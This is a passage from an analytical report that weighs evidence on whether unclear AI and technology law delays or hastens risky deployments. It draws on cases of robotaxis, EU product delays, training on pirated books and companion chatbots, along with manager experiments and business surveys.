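A rush of launches in late 2027 would still mostly be evidence of anticipation, because developers now know the date. The period from November 2025 to June 2026 is the better test of ambiguity, because developers did not yet know whether the cut-off would move. If launches of hiring and credit systems rose in the EU during those months but not elsewhere, doubt about the date probably hastened them. If EU launches fell, more developers were probably waiting for legislators to decide.

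To tell whether the public was worse off, researchers would need to compare systems launched shortly before a cut-off with those launched well before or after it. Besides launch dates, they would need to know how long developers tested each system, how often it made serious mistakes, and how soon anyone fixed those mistakes. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 after a year of testing may do less harm than one launched in 2028 with complete paperwork and a month of testing.

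## What AI developers did where the law was unsettled

Some laws let a company launch a product unless a rule forbids it, while others require permission first. Unsettled rules should have opposite effects in these two cases. A company that needs permission has to wait longer for it, as Stern found with medical devices, while one that doesn't can decide for itself how much legal risk to take, as Uber did.

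The default also affects the chance of a penalty. Regulators can easily prove that a company has no permit, but may struggle to prove that its product fell short of "an appropriate level of accuracy". Even where regulators have few staff, a permit requirement can therefore raise the chance of enforcement above about 62%, the level at which the developer of the hiring tool stops launching early.

### Self-driving cars with and without permits

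PerceptIn, a start-up founded in 2016, ran self-driving vehicles under several legal defaults. Wu and Liu (2021) gave the company's own account in *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape*.

| Place | Rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | Almost no test permits existed | Other start-ups tested on highways and rural roads; PerceptIn kept to private sites and 20 miles an hour |
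| A European city, from late 2018 | No tests on any road without a permit | Launch took more than seven months, and the permit lasted one month |
| Japan | National approval first, then local | Expansion took more than 12 months, but PerceptIn did not have to repeat the first certification |
| United States | Each city decided, with little state or federal guidance | Test data from California did not help in Indiana |

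Wu and Liu say the lack of permits in China pushed start-ups into tests that put the public's lives at risk. PerceptIn responded to the same gap by testing in factories and on school campuses, so missing rules led some companies to take risks and at least one to be careful. In the European city, no company could legally take that risk.

PerceptIn needed at least eight months to go from technical readiness to commercial deployment, and spent 42% of its annual budget on regulatory matters. Wu and Liu give 13% as the average for software companies. Some of this cost came from strict rules rather than unclear ones, since a European city wanted answers on more than 40 driving scenarios. But Wu and Liu also complain that they had no explicit instructions, and they wanted standardised rules. They offer no figures on how many start-ups tested dangerously in China.

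Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began under permissive rules. In June 2025, companies could run driverless cars in Texas without special authorisation if they met basic requirements such as insurance and registration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas lawmakers request Tesla delay rollout of robotaxis*. The legislature had passed a stricter law in May, which the governor had not yet signed. It would require companies to get approval from the state's motor vehicle department from 1 September. The conditions included obeying traffic law, meeting federal safety standards and being able to reach a safe state if the driving system failed, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxi*.

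Seven Democratic legislators asked Tesla to postpone its robotaxi launch, planned for 22 June, until the law took effect. Days earlier, a campaign group called the Dawn Project had staged a demonstration of Tesla's driving software. The group said the software passed a stopped school bus and hit child mannequins in all eight runs. It opposes the software and ran the test with anti-Tesla activists, so the result is weak evidence about the robotaxis.

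Tesla went ahead with its robotaxi launch on 22 June, using about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reported that within days the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, was looking into traffic violations.

Tesla did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the legislators' letter, but it had commercial reasons not to delay its robotaxis. TTNews' *Democratic Lawmakers Try to Delay Tesla's Robotaxi Rollout* reported that Tesla's shares had fallen 20% that year, that hopes for robotaxis explained much of their partial recovery, and that its rival Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin.

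The new law probably did not determine when Tesla launched. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told investors in January 2025 that the service would start in June, months before the legislature passed the bill. The conditions in the legislators' letter also covered services that were already running, so starting ten weeks early brought no lasting exemption. Tesla also knew most of what the law would require and when. The launch therefore shows what a company may do when it needs no permit, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ambiguity.

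A better example of ambiguity is Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, accelerator or mirrors. Tesla began selling rides in it in September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation a day later (CultureMap Austin, *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin*, 2026). The investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles, and NHTSA is asking how Tesla concluded that they meet federal safety standards (Andersen, *Musks förarlösa taxi har börjat rulla på vägarna i Texas*, 2026). US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could act on its own reading of standards written for cars with drivers.

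Tesla also had some reason to expect more lenient treatment. In July, *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) had reported that new federal rules could make it easier to deploy vehicles without manual controls. If NHTSA instead finds that the Cybercab breaks federal standards, Tesla could also have trouble in Texas, where state authorisation depends on meeting them.

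Tesla's service has continued under the stricter Texas law but has grown far more slowly than the company planned. Musk had forecast at least 500 vehicles in the Austin area by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Tesla had 59 across three Texas cities, a number it disclosed only because of new regulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors.

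Tesla's crash record is still too short to show how risky the launch was. 吴 (2026, *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？*) found that Tesla seemed to have the best accident record in the US, but with a far smaller fleet and far fewer miles than Waymo. Tesla has since passed one million unsupervised miles, and Waymo is some 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a robotaxi fleet several times as deadly as human drivers would probably still have killed nobody in its first million miles.

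California, by contrast, requires permits for driverless cars. When Tesla started carrying passengers in the San Francisco area in July 2025, it put human drivers behind the wheel. This comparison is unusually useful because the company, software and summer were the same. But permits can't explain everything. Tesla had also planned to expand quickly to Florida, which requires no such permit, but had not done so by June 2026. It missed its target even in Austin, so the technology was probably slowing its expansion too.

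Waymo obtained California's permits and runs a large service there, so a permit system doesn't keep every company out. Permits also let regulators stop a company quickly. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. Texas didn't gain comparable powers until the 2025 law.

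### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies most often blame two EU laws for delays: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest technology platforms open up to rivals. Neither law requires companies to get permission before launching an AI assistant, but companies held products back. Euronews (2025) gives the dates for Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

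| Product | US launch | EU launch | Law or reason cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | Spring 2025 | Data protection |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | Nine months later, in eight of 27 countries at first | Regulatory burden |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | DMA |
| Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not stated |
| Siri AI on iPhones | 2026, in beta | Not yet | DMA |

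Meta faced real doubt about the law. In March 2024 the company told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. A month later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

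Others shared Meta's view that the rules were unclear. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* said the GDPR takes no clear position on collecting data from websites, and national regulators had reached slightly different conclusions. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked its European counterparts for a formal opinion, partly for clarity. They issued one that December, and Meta revised its plan and scheduled training to begin on 27 May 2025.

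Meta's explanation for delaying its AI assistant in Europe doesn't fully fit the dates. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Meta privacy executive Fratta (2024) argued that without European data the company could offer only a "second-rate experience" and so could not launch the assistant. But according to Euronews (2025), Meta announced the EU launch in April 2025, before it began training on European data. Fratta also wrote that Meta was highly confident its approach was lawful, so the company seems to have worried more about what regulators would do than about what the law meant.

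Other developers took the risk. Fratta complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the EU in November 2022, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked it four months later. OpenAI added privacy notices and controls and restored the service within about a month. Meta had more to lose in 2024 than OpenAI had in 2022. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Meta would have been about $6.6 billion. This difference fits the earlier prediction that an unclear rule restrains rich companies more than start-ups.

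The delay also led Meta to add safeguards. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists them, including a simpler objection form, longer notice to users, removal of identifying details and filters on the model's output. The regulator was describing its own success and had not yet seen Meta's report on how well these safeguards worked.

Apple's latest delay looks more like a response to strict law. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (June 2026) announced that the new assistant would not come to EU iPhones and iPads. Apple said regulators would require it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' devices from the first day, which it considered unsafe. It had offered to phase in access over 18 months through an intermediary program.

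The European Commission replied that nothing in the DMA prohibited the launch and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both accounts imply that Apple knew what the Commission wanted, and the two sides mainly disagreed over whether Apple should have to do it.

Apple made Siri AI available on Macs in the EU, where the DMA's access rules for iPhones do not apply, so a general fear of European AI or privacy law probably does not explain the delay on iPhones. The Mac release also weakens the theory in mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) that Apple blamed the EU because the product was not finished. Apple may still be using the delay to bargain. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suspects Apple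 hopes frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission. By November Apple and the Commission appeared to be making progress, and mobiFlip guessed that Siri AI would launch in spring 2027.

In 2024, Apple delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU, citing "regulatory uncertainties" over the Digital Markets Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection between the delay and those concerns unclear. The features reached EU iPhones about six months after their US launch.

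Companies hold products back less often than famous delays suggest. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) noted that companies also blame the AI Act, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release.

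The gap between the EU and the UK is informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes it to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. Only the slow explanation is regulatory ambiguity, and the data can't show how much each cause contributed. Delays also became less common over time. Clearer guidance may be the reason, but the companies had also built up their legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026.

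Most of these cases concern availability rather than risky deployment. Anthropic delayed the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU by 71 days, but developers there could already build the model into their own products. Consumer and civil society groups told Euronews (2025) that Europeans were not missing out. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, is closer to a high-stakes case. It withdrew from the EU and UK, citing regulatory risk, according to FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an opinion article by two DLA Piper lawyers. The article gives no figures on how often the service's answers would have helped or misled doctors, so it doesn't show whether patients gained or lost from the withdrawal.

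### Books used to train models

Under copyright law, anyone who copies a protected book needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. In the United States, AI developers have relied on the fair use exception, which courts judge case by case, looking mainly at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. No agency checks the copying beforehand, so a developer can copy first and argue fair use later if the owner sues.

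Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, before any court had ruled on whether training a language model was fair use. It released its first Claude model in March 2023. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company could have bought the books but wanted to avoid the legal and business "slog". It later grew more cautious for legal reasons and spent millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books, but it kept training and selling its models.

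US courts gave mixed answers in 2025:

- In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross's product was not a generative model.
- On 23 June, Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by 13 authors. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors had made the wrong arguments.

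US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts for wilful infringement. For about 500,000 works, Anthropic could have owed between $375 million and $75 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not license future training.

Anthropic's settlement was large but came late. At a 10% discount rate, $1.5 billion due in four years is worth about $1 billion today. The payment was also less than 1% of the company's value, which investors put at $183 billion in the month it settled. Its founders could not have known in 2021 that the settlement would be so small relative to the company's value. But a start-up that expected either to fail or to become very valuable had little reason to let a lawsuit years away stop it.

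Developers have sold models for years without knowing whether the training was lawful, because trial court rulings do not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has not decided the question. In June 2026, an FII Institute article still listed intellectual property lawsuits among the main disputes over chatbots.

This case concerns training rather than deployment, and the harm is mainly lost income for authors. It is relevant to risky deployment because the companies sold the resulting models before the people who might lose income could object. It is weak evidence of whether a developer would take the same risk if the possible harm were physical injury.

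### Companion chatbots for teenagers

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, some of which act as friends or romantic partners. It opened to the public in September 2022 and accepted users aged 13 and over in the United States. No state had a law on companion chatbots, and the company needed no permit. It was also unclear whether product liability law covered a chatbot's words, or whether the First Amendment would protect them.

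Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders, had worked on a similar chatbot at Google before leaving. He later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. The well-known company held back while the start-up launched, which is the same sorting effect as in the earlier example of CV sorters.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies that September.

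Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

State laws took effect at about the same time, New York's in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California's law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. It does not ban minors from using companion chatbots, so Character.AI went further than the law required. Lawsuits and publicity probably influenced the company's decision more than the text of the rules did, but the decision came only after teenagers had been using its chatbots for more than three years.

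These chatbots are a clear case of risky deployment, because the alleged harm is severe and the users are children. They also suggest that legal ambiguity may not delay the most harmful products. According to FII Institute's article, the AI Act treated chatbots as typical lower-risk systems unless they were put to one of its listed sensitive uses. A developer looking to Europe for a hint of future US rules would have seen little reason to wait.

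### What separated waiting from launching

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Authority that could intervene early | Possible penalty | Who bears the harm | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in California | State agencies that issue permits | Loss of the right to operate | Passengers and other road users | Used human drivers |
| Tesla in Texas, June 2025 | None at state level | Lawsuits or a recall | Passengers and other road users | Launched |
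| Meta AI in the EU | Irish privacy regulator | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover | People whose posts it used | Waited |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones | European Commission | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Rival assistants and their users | Waited |
| Training on pirated books | None | Up to $150,000 per work | Authors | Copied the books and sold models |
| Companion chatbots | None | Lawsuits | Children and their families | Launched |

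An authority's power to intervene early predicts these decisions better than whether the law formally required permission. Developers went ahead without the permission copyright law requires because nobody was in a position to stop them. Meta waited to launch its assistant in the EU, even though the law did not require approval, because a regulator was examining its plan and could order it to stop. DLA Piper's lawyers similarly argue that the risk of later lawsuits in the United States does not halt innovation the way rules imposed in advance do.

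Developers' behavior may have depended more on how quickly the law could be enforced than on the size of the penalty. The maximum copyright liability for 500,000 books was more than ten times the largest fine Meta faced under the GDPR. But a regulator can block a service within months, as Italy did with ChatGPT, while authors had to wait four years for a settlement.

Competition doesn't explain well why some companies launched and others waited, because nearly all of them had strong rivals. Tesla launched when it was behind Waymo, but Meta waited in Europe even though OpenAI was ahead of it there. Fear of losing a market may make a company launch sooner if it is free to do so, but it did not outweigh a regulator's objection.

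In every case the harm would fall partly or wholly on outsiders, so who would suffer it doesn't matter much either. The cases differ in whether somebody could act for those outsiders in time. Road users in California had a permit agency and Facebook users had the Irish regulator, but authors and teenagers had to rely mostly on lawsuits afterwards.

A serious objection to this evidence is that the companies that waited were mostly American firms holding back from a foreign market, while those that launched did so at home. Meta could earn money from its assistant in the United States while it negotiated with regulators in Dublin, so waiting cost it less than staying out of its main market would have cost Character.AI. Tesla's contrasting conduct in Texas and California largely avoids this problem, so it is better evidence than the European delays, even though it involves only one company.

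The way these cases became well known also distorts the comparison. A launch makes news when somebody dies or sues, while a decision to wait usually makes news only if the company announces it. Companies that want looser rules have a motive to announce it and blame the regulator. Products that cautious firms quietly dropped are missing. GovAI's count avoids part of this bias because it includes releases that arrived on time, but it covers only four companies and no robotaxis or companion apps.

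## What businesses say in surveys and experiments

Surveys can reveal AI projects that companies postponed or dropped without announcing it, if respondents know why and are willing to say. Researchers can also run experiments in which they give managers different information about the law and compare the managers' plans.

### An experiment with American managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues ran the best-designed study, a randomised experiment reported in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). In August 2019 they recruited American managers through an online survey panel. They kept 1,245 of the 2,610 respondents, mainly dropping those who weren't managers or whose businesses had fewer than 50 employees. The managers worked in healthcare, retail and wholesale, or the car and transport industry.

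Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting from it. The control group then read about issues a company should consider, such as bias and safety, with no mention of the law. Each of the other four groups read about one kind of rule instead. All the managers then said in how many business processes, from zero to ten or more, they would use AI over the next year. The average answer was 3.4.

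| What the managers read about | Change in number of processes | Change in share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 | +3.0 points |
| The approach of their industry's own regulator | −0.39 | +2.2 points |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | −0.62 | +2.7 points |
| California's new privacy law | −0.44 | +0.4 points |

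The general bill cut planned adoption by about 16%, and a reminder of existing law cut it by about 18%. The drop under the industry regulator's rules could be due to chance, as could the privacy law's effect on strategy budgets. Lee and colleagues conclude that rules from an industry's own regulator deter adoption less than a general law does. The evidence for this is weak, because the two effects differ by only 0.17 processes, well within the margin of error of either estimate.

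All four texts led managers to rate safety and accidents as more important. Those who read about existing law or the privacy law also planned to hire more managers, while plans for other staff hardly changed. The extra money for strategy came mostly from training employees and buying AI packages. The managers planned to use AI in fewer places and worried more about safety, but a company that trains its recruiters less may use a CV sorter less carefully. The experiment didn't cover how thoroughly companies would test their systems, so it can't show whether each system would do less harm.

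Companies with revenue below $10 million cut their planned adoption of AI by about a fifth, whichever text their managers read. Larger companies made smaller cuts, which could have been due to chance. The experiment measured how widely companies would use AI rather than how carefully, so these results don't contradict the prediction that firms with little to lose take the least care when the law is vague.

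In retail, planned adoption fell by 23% to 28%. In the car and transport industry it didn't fall, perhaps because the regulator there was trying to remove barriers to self-driving cars. But the experiment included only about 230 managers from that industry, split among five groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

None of the texts was designed to test ambiguity. Managers read in the general text that the Act was "expected to go into effect in 2020" when it was only a bill, which made the law sound more settled than it was. In a September 2019 abstract, the researchers wrote that "AI regulation" reduces adoption, and by November they had changed this to "information about AI regulation".

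The reminder of existing law comes closest to a test of ambiguity. Managers were told only that negligence law "may require" care and that employment law creates a "risk" of liability. Lee and colleagues think adoption fell because managers were unsure how these laws applied to AI. But some managers may not have thought about being sued until they saw the reminder, and it would have made them less willing to adopt AI even if the law had been clear.

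The experiment is also seven years old. The managers made their plans before ChatGPT existed, when a company lost less by staying out of AI for a year. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* notes that the experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) published the final version as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*.

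### Business surveys that seem to disagree

More recent surveys ask companies directly, and their main findings conflict. *AI Governance* (2023), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that businesses do not feel able to "wait and see" on AI. A little over a year later, another law firm, Dentons, found most business leaders doing just that, according to Legal IT Insider's *Dentons report*. Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation* reported a poll for Dataiku, a company that sells an AI platform. Two American law firms published surveys in 2026. Womble Bond Dickinson's is *Emerging Tech, Escalating Risks*, and Littler's results appear in The Global Legal Post's *US businesses expect impacts from AI policy or regulatory changes*.

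| Sponsor | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | 600 leaders in the US, UK, Europe, Asia Pacific and Middle East | An "urgency to adopt AI" |
| Dentons | 450 leaders in the UK, Ireland and Middle East | 69% are delaying important AI investment decisions |
| Dataiku | 500 chief executives of large companies in the UK, France, Germany and US | 26% in the UK and 59% in France have delayed an AI initiative |
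| Womble Bond Dickinson | Its clients; number not given | 42% have not changed their AI plans; 33% are unsure how federal policy will affect them |
| Littler | More than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and HR staff | 84% expect AI policy changes to affect their workplace within a year |

*AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty* (Jones, 2024) also reported the Dentons figure that November. The figure is about investment decisions, not launches. The leaders said they were delaying because they expected more regulation. This doesn't show that ambiguity was the cause, because a company can also postpone spending when it is sure that stricter rules are coming. Dentons' regional chief executive inferred that companies were pausing "by a matter of years", because most expected to spend more on AI in three years' time. But a company expanding its use of AI as fast as it could would also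 expect to spend more.

Dataiku came closer to measuring ambiguity by asking about "unclear or evolving regulations". Across all four countries, more than a third of the chief executives reported delays, and 32% had cancelled or abandoned projects, according to ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race*. But France also has stricter AI rules than the UK, and the poll can't separate the effects of strictness from those of ambiguity.

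Large companies run many AI projects, and a chief executive can answer yes if only one is late. If regulation delayed one project in ten, and each company had ten projects, about 65% of companies would report a delay. A high percentage of companies can therefore report delays even if few projects are delayed and most companies keep to their overall plans.

Womble Bond Dickinson's result is also hard to interpret because a company whose plans have not changed may be going ahead, or may have decided a year ago to wait and still be waiting. Among companies with unchanged plans, 40% cited a lack of regulatory clarity and only 20% cited state or local enforcement. The firm's summary doesn't make clear whether they cited the lack of clarity as a reason for keeping their plans or as a complaint.

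Littler's question measures expectations, so it doesn't show whether a company will wait or hurry. The share expecting AI policy to affect them doubled from 42% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share with a formal AI policy rose from 38% to 68%, although only 55% had a review or approval process for AI tools. So these employers were writing rules for AI while continuing to adopt it, and many did not check the tools first.

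The sponsors also sell services related to their findings. Dentons diagnosed an "ambiguity trap" and recommended a governance framework, which is the kind of work it does for clients. DLA Piper's opposite finding also favors its business, because a company that can't wait needs legal advice quickly. Womble Bond Dickinson's article is labeled "Attorney Advertising". These interests help explain each firm's choice of headline, but they don't make the survey answers false.

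People's actions also differ a good deal from what they say they might do. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey of European founders in which 24% had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The European Commission's research centre estimates that 3.3% to 4.3% of venture-backed start-ups relocate. The two groups of companies aren't identical, but most founders who consider leaving evidently stay.

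### Developers who reported delays

The claim that nearly 60% of European developers have delayed launches comes from TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). In August and September 2025, the polling company surveyed owners and senior managers at 557 small technology companies, about half of which developed AI. Among the developers, 14% said regulations had delayed product development significantly, 45% said somewhat, and 38% reported no delay.

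The sponsor, a trade group called the App Association, calls these "launch delays" in its summary. For more than half of the developers, the most advanced product was still a prototype or a pilot, which means many of them were describing slow development of something they had not yet tried to launch. The summary also reports that 44% of American developers had experienced delays, in a country with no general AI law. The gap of about 15 percentage points is a better guide to what European rules add than the full 59%. But the European figure includes the UK, where the AI Act does not apply.

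When TechnoMetrica asked developers what had caused delays, 21% named compliance and approval processes, 18% named privacy and security rules, and 16% named regulatory uncertainty, so at most 16% blamed ambiguity.

The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When companies could select any number of concerns about AI, 29% chose "unclear or restrictive" regulation, an option that combines ambiguous rules with strict ones. When they had to choose their main concern, 9% picked it. Only 6% of AI users mentioned uncertainty when asked how regulation affected their adoption of AI.

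The App Association's summary omits that 61% of the companies expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. That question was also leading, because it supplied a favorable reason for the speedup. In the group's press release, its president urged American lawmakers to "take note" of the gap with Europe.

The App Association also estimated what late access to AI models costs European companies, but it mistakenly left out how much money AI saves. It multiplied a typical company's operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of companies that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depends on the delayed models (assumed to be 50%) and the share that companies can't recover by other means (assumed to be 70%). The result for a year's delay is $313,000. Including the survey's own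 figure for AI savings, 8.9% of costs, reduces the loss to about $28,000.

DLA Piper's lawyers have since cited the survey's 60% figure without its context. Their FII Institute article attributes it to a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms, but that total includes American companies, and the percentage comes from roughly 280 European developers.

### Systems that are hard to classify

The same article claims that 40% of European AI start-ups "weren't sure" which of the AI Act's risk classes they belonged in. The number matches one in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a study of AI systems rather than start-ups by the German AI initiative appliedAI. The initiative took 106 systems that companies use for tasks such as hiring and tried to classify them under drafts of the Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide on the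 other 40%.

According to the *Risk Classification Database* (2024), appliedAI Institute for Europe classified the systems itself from an existing library of examples, without answers from the companies. The Institute notes that it labelled some systems unclear because their descriptions lacked detail. A company knows its own product better, though it may know less about the law.

The Institute later repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* It used a language model to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups, and lawyers checked the results. The Institute could not classify 69 of the start-ups (11%). Of the rest, 25% had at least one high-risk use.

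The fall from 40% to 11% doesn't prove that the law became clearer, because the second study used different systems and a different method as well as the final text of the Act. The Institute argues that the European Commission was wrong to expect only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. But the Commission estimated the share of applications, while the Institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any one of its uses was. The average start-up had about four uses.

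Classification is still difficult in practice. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, describe it as complex and requiring a combination of legal, technical and industry expertise. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* add practical examples, which should help with ordinary cases.

These studies are useful because, unlike the business surveys, they measure ambiguity itself. They show that a developer of a hiring or infrastructure system may have had good reason to be unsure of its duties. They do not cover whether that developer then waited, launched or changed its product.

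### Official statistics and the UK's findings

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys about 157,000 businesses and, unlike a law firm, does not sell legal services. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) used its data for 24 industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. They compared the share of businesses in each industry that used AI with the share that named various obstacles.

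AI use was lower in industries where more businesses worried about legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy. Over the five years studied, this link weakened, while the link between lower AI use and practical obstacles, such as a lack of data, skills or compatible systems, grew stronger. During those years, the EU proposed, negotiated and began to apply the AI Act. If doubt about the Act had begun to slow adoption substantially, the link with legal concerns would probably have strengthened.

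Cette and colleagues combined legal uncertainty with ethical and privacy concerns, so a shrinking effect of ethical and privacy concerns could hide a growing effect of legal uncertainty. They also warn that cause and effect may run the other way, because businesses that use more AI discover more obstacles. The businesses in Eurostat's data are mostly ordinary employers, so the results provide little evidence about developers.

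The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings several regulators together, ran its own survey and interviews. In *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), DRCF researcher Stergios Aidinlis reports that businesses wanted examples and templates showing how existing rules apply, not more rules. But he concludes that "much of the real delay is organisational". About 29% of respondents named a lack of technical skills as a main hurdle.

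The interviews include one clear case of ambiguity affecting products. AI companies and law firms said that regulators had not explained where legal research ends and regulated legal advice begins, and that this influenced whether a start-up would pursue a product. The article doesn't report its sample size or how many companies dropped a product, and it does not represent the regulators' views. Some answers seem implausibly good. For example, 88% of businesses said they used formal standards such as ISO 42001, a demanding standard for managing AI.

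Aidinlis found that small and medium-sized businesses mostly buy generative AI rather than build it. The other surveys also reached many buyers, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict between surveys that find delay and developers that keep launching. An employer that isn't sure about the law can put off buying a CV sorter for a year without losing much, while the developer goes on selling it to other customers. The employer could then accurately report a delay even though the developer had none to report.

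### Were the delayed projects risky?

None of these surveys reports which projects companies delayed, so they can't show whether ambiguity protected anyone. TechnoMetrica's figures offer only a hint. AI users most often applied the technology to software development (56%), data analysis (54%) and security (48%), while 21% used it in human resources. If companies delayed all kinds of projects at the same rate, most of the delayed ones would have posed little danger to outsiders.

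Companies may not treat every kind of AI project equally. According to Aidinlis, businesses and public bodies start with internal tasks before they use AI with customers. Projects that affect the public would then be the ones that wait, which fits the view that regulatory ambiguity slows risky deployment. But the same order would make sense without any legal doubt, since a mistake in an internal summary is less embarrassing than one sent to a customer.

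TechnoMetrica also found that 35% of developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules, and that these changes most often involved data handling and safety checks. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* presented this as a downside of regulation. The results don't show whether developers cut safety checks or had to add them. If they added them, the products probably became safer.

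The share of AI projects that companies delay doesn't show how much the delays protect the public. Suppose companies plan 200 AI systems, 40 of which could seriously harm outsiders, and then delay 50. The public gains a good deal of protection if the delayed systems include 30 of those 40, but almost none if they include only two. In both cases, a survey would find that companies had delayed 25% of their projects.

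The surveys also cover only delay, so they don't show how many companies brought a launch forward to beat a rule or cut testing because they couldn't tell how much the law required.

### A survey that could tell

A better survey would ask about individual systems. Each company would list every AI system it had planned to launch or start using in the past two years, with the planned and actual dates. It would do this before seeing any questions about regulation, so that they didn't prompt it to blame the law. Listing every system would also remove the distortion that makes large companies look slow.

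The company would then describe what each system does and whom it affects. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Survey* asks for a system's purpose, its users and the people affected, so researchers could reuse its questions. People outside the company would estimate each system's expected harm without knowing whether it had launched early, late or on time. Because most AI systems are fairly harmless, researchers would need to survey extra developers of hiring, credit and medical tools.

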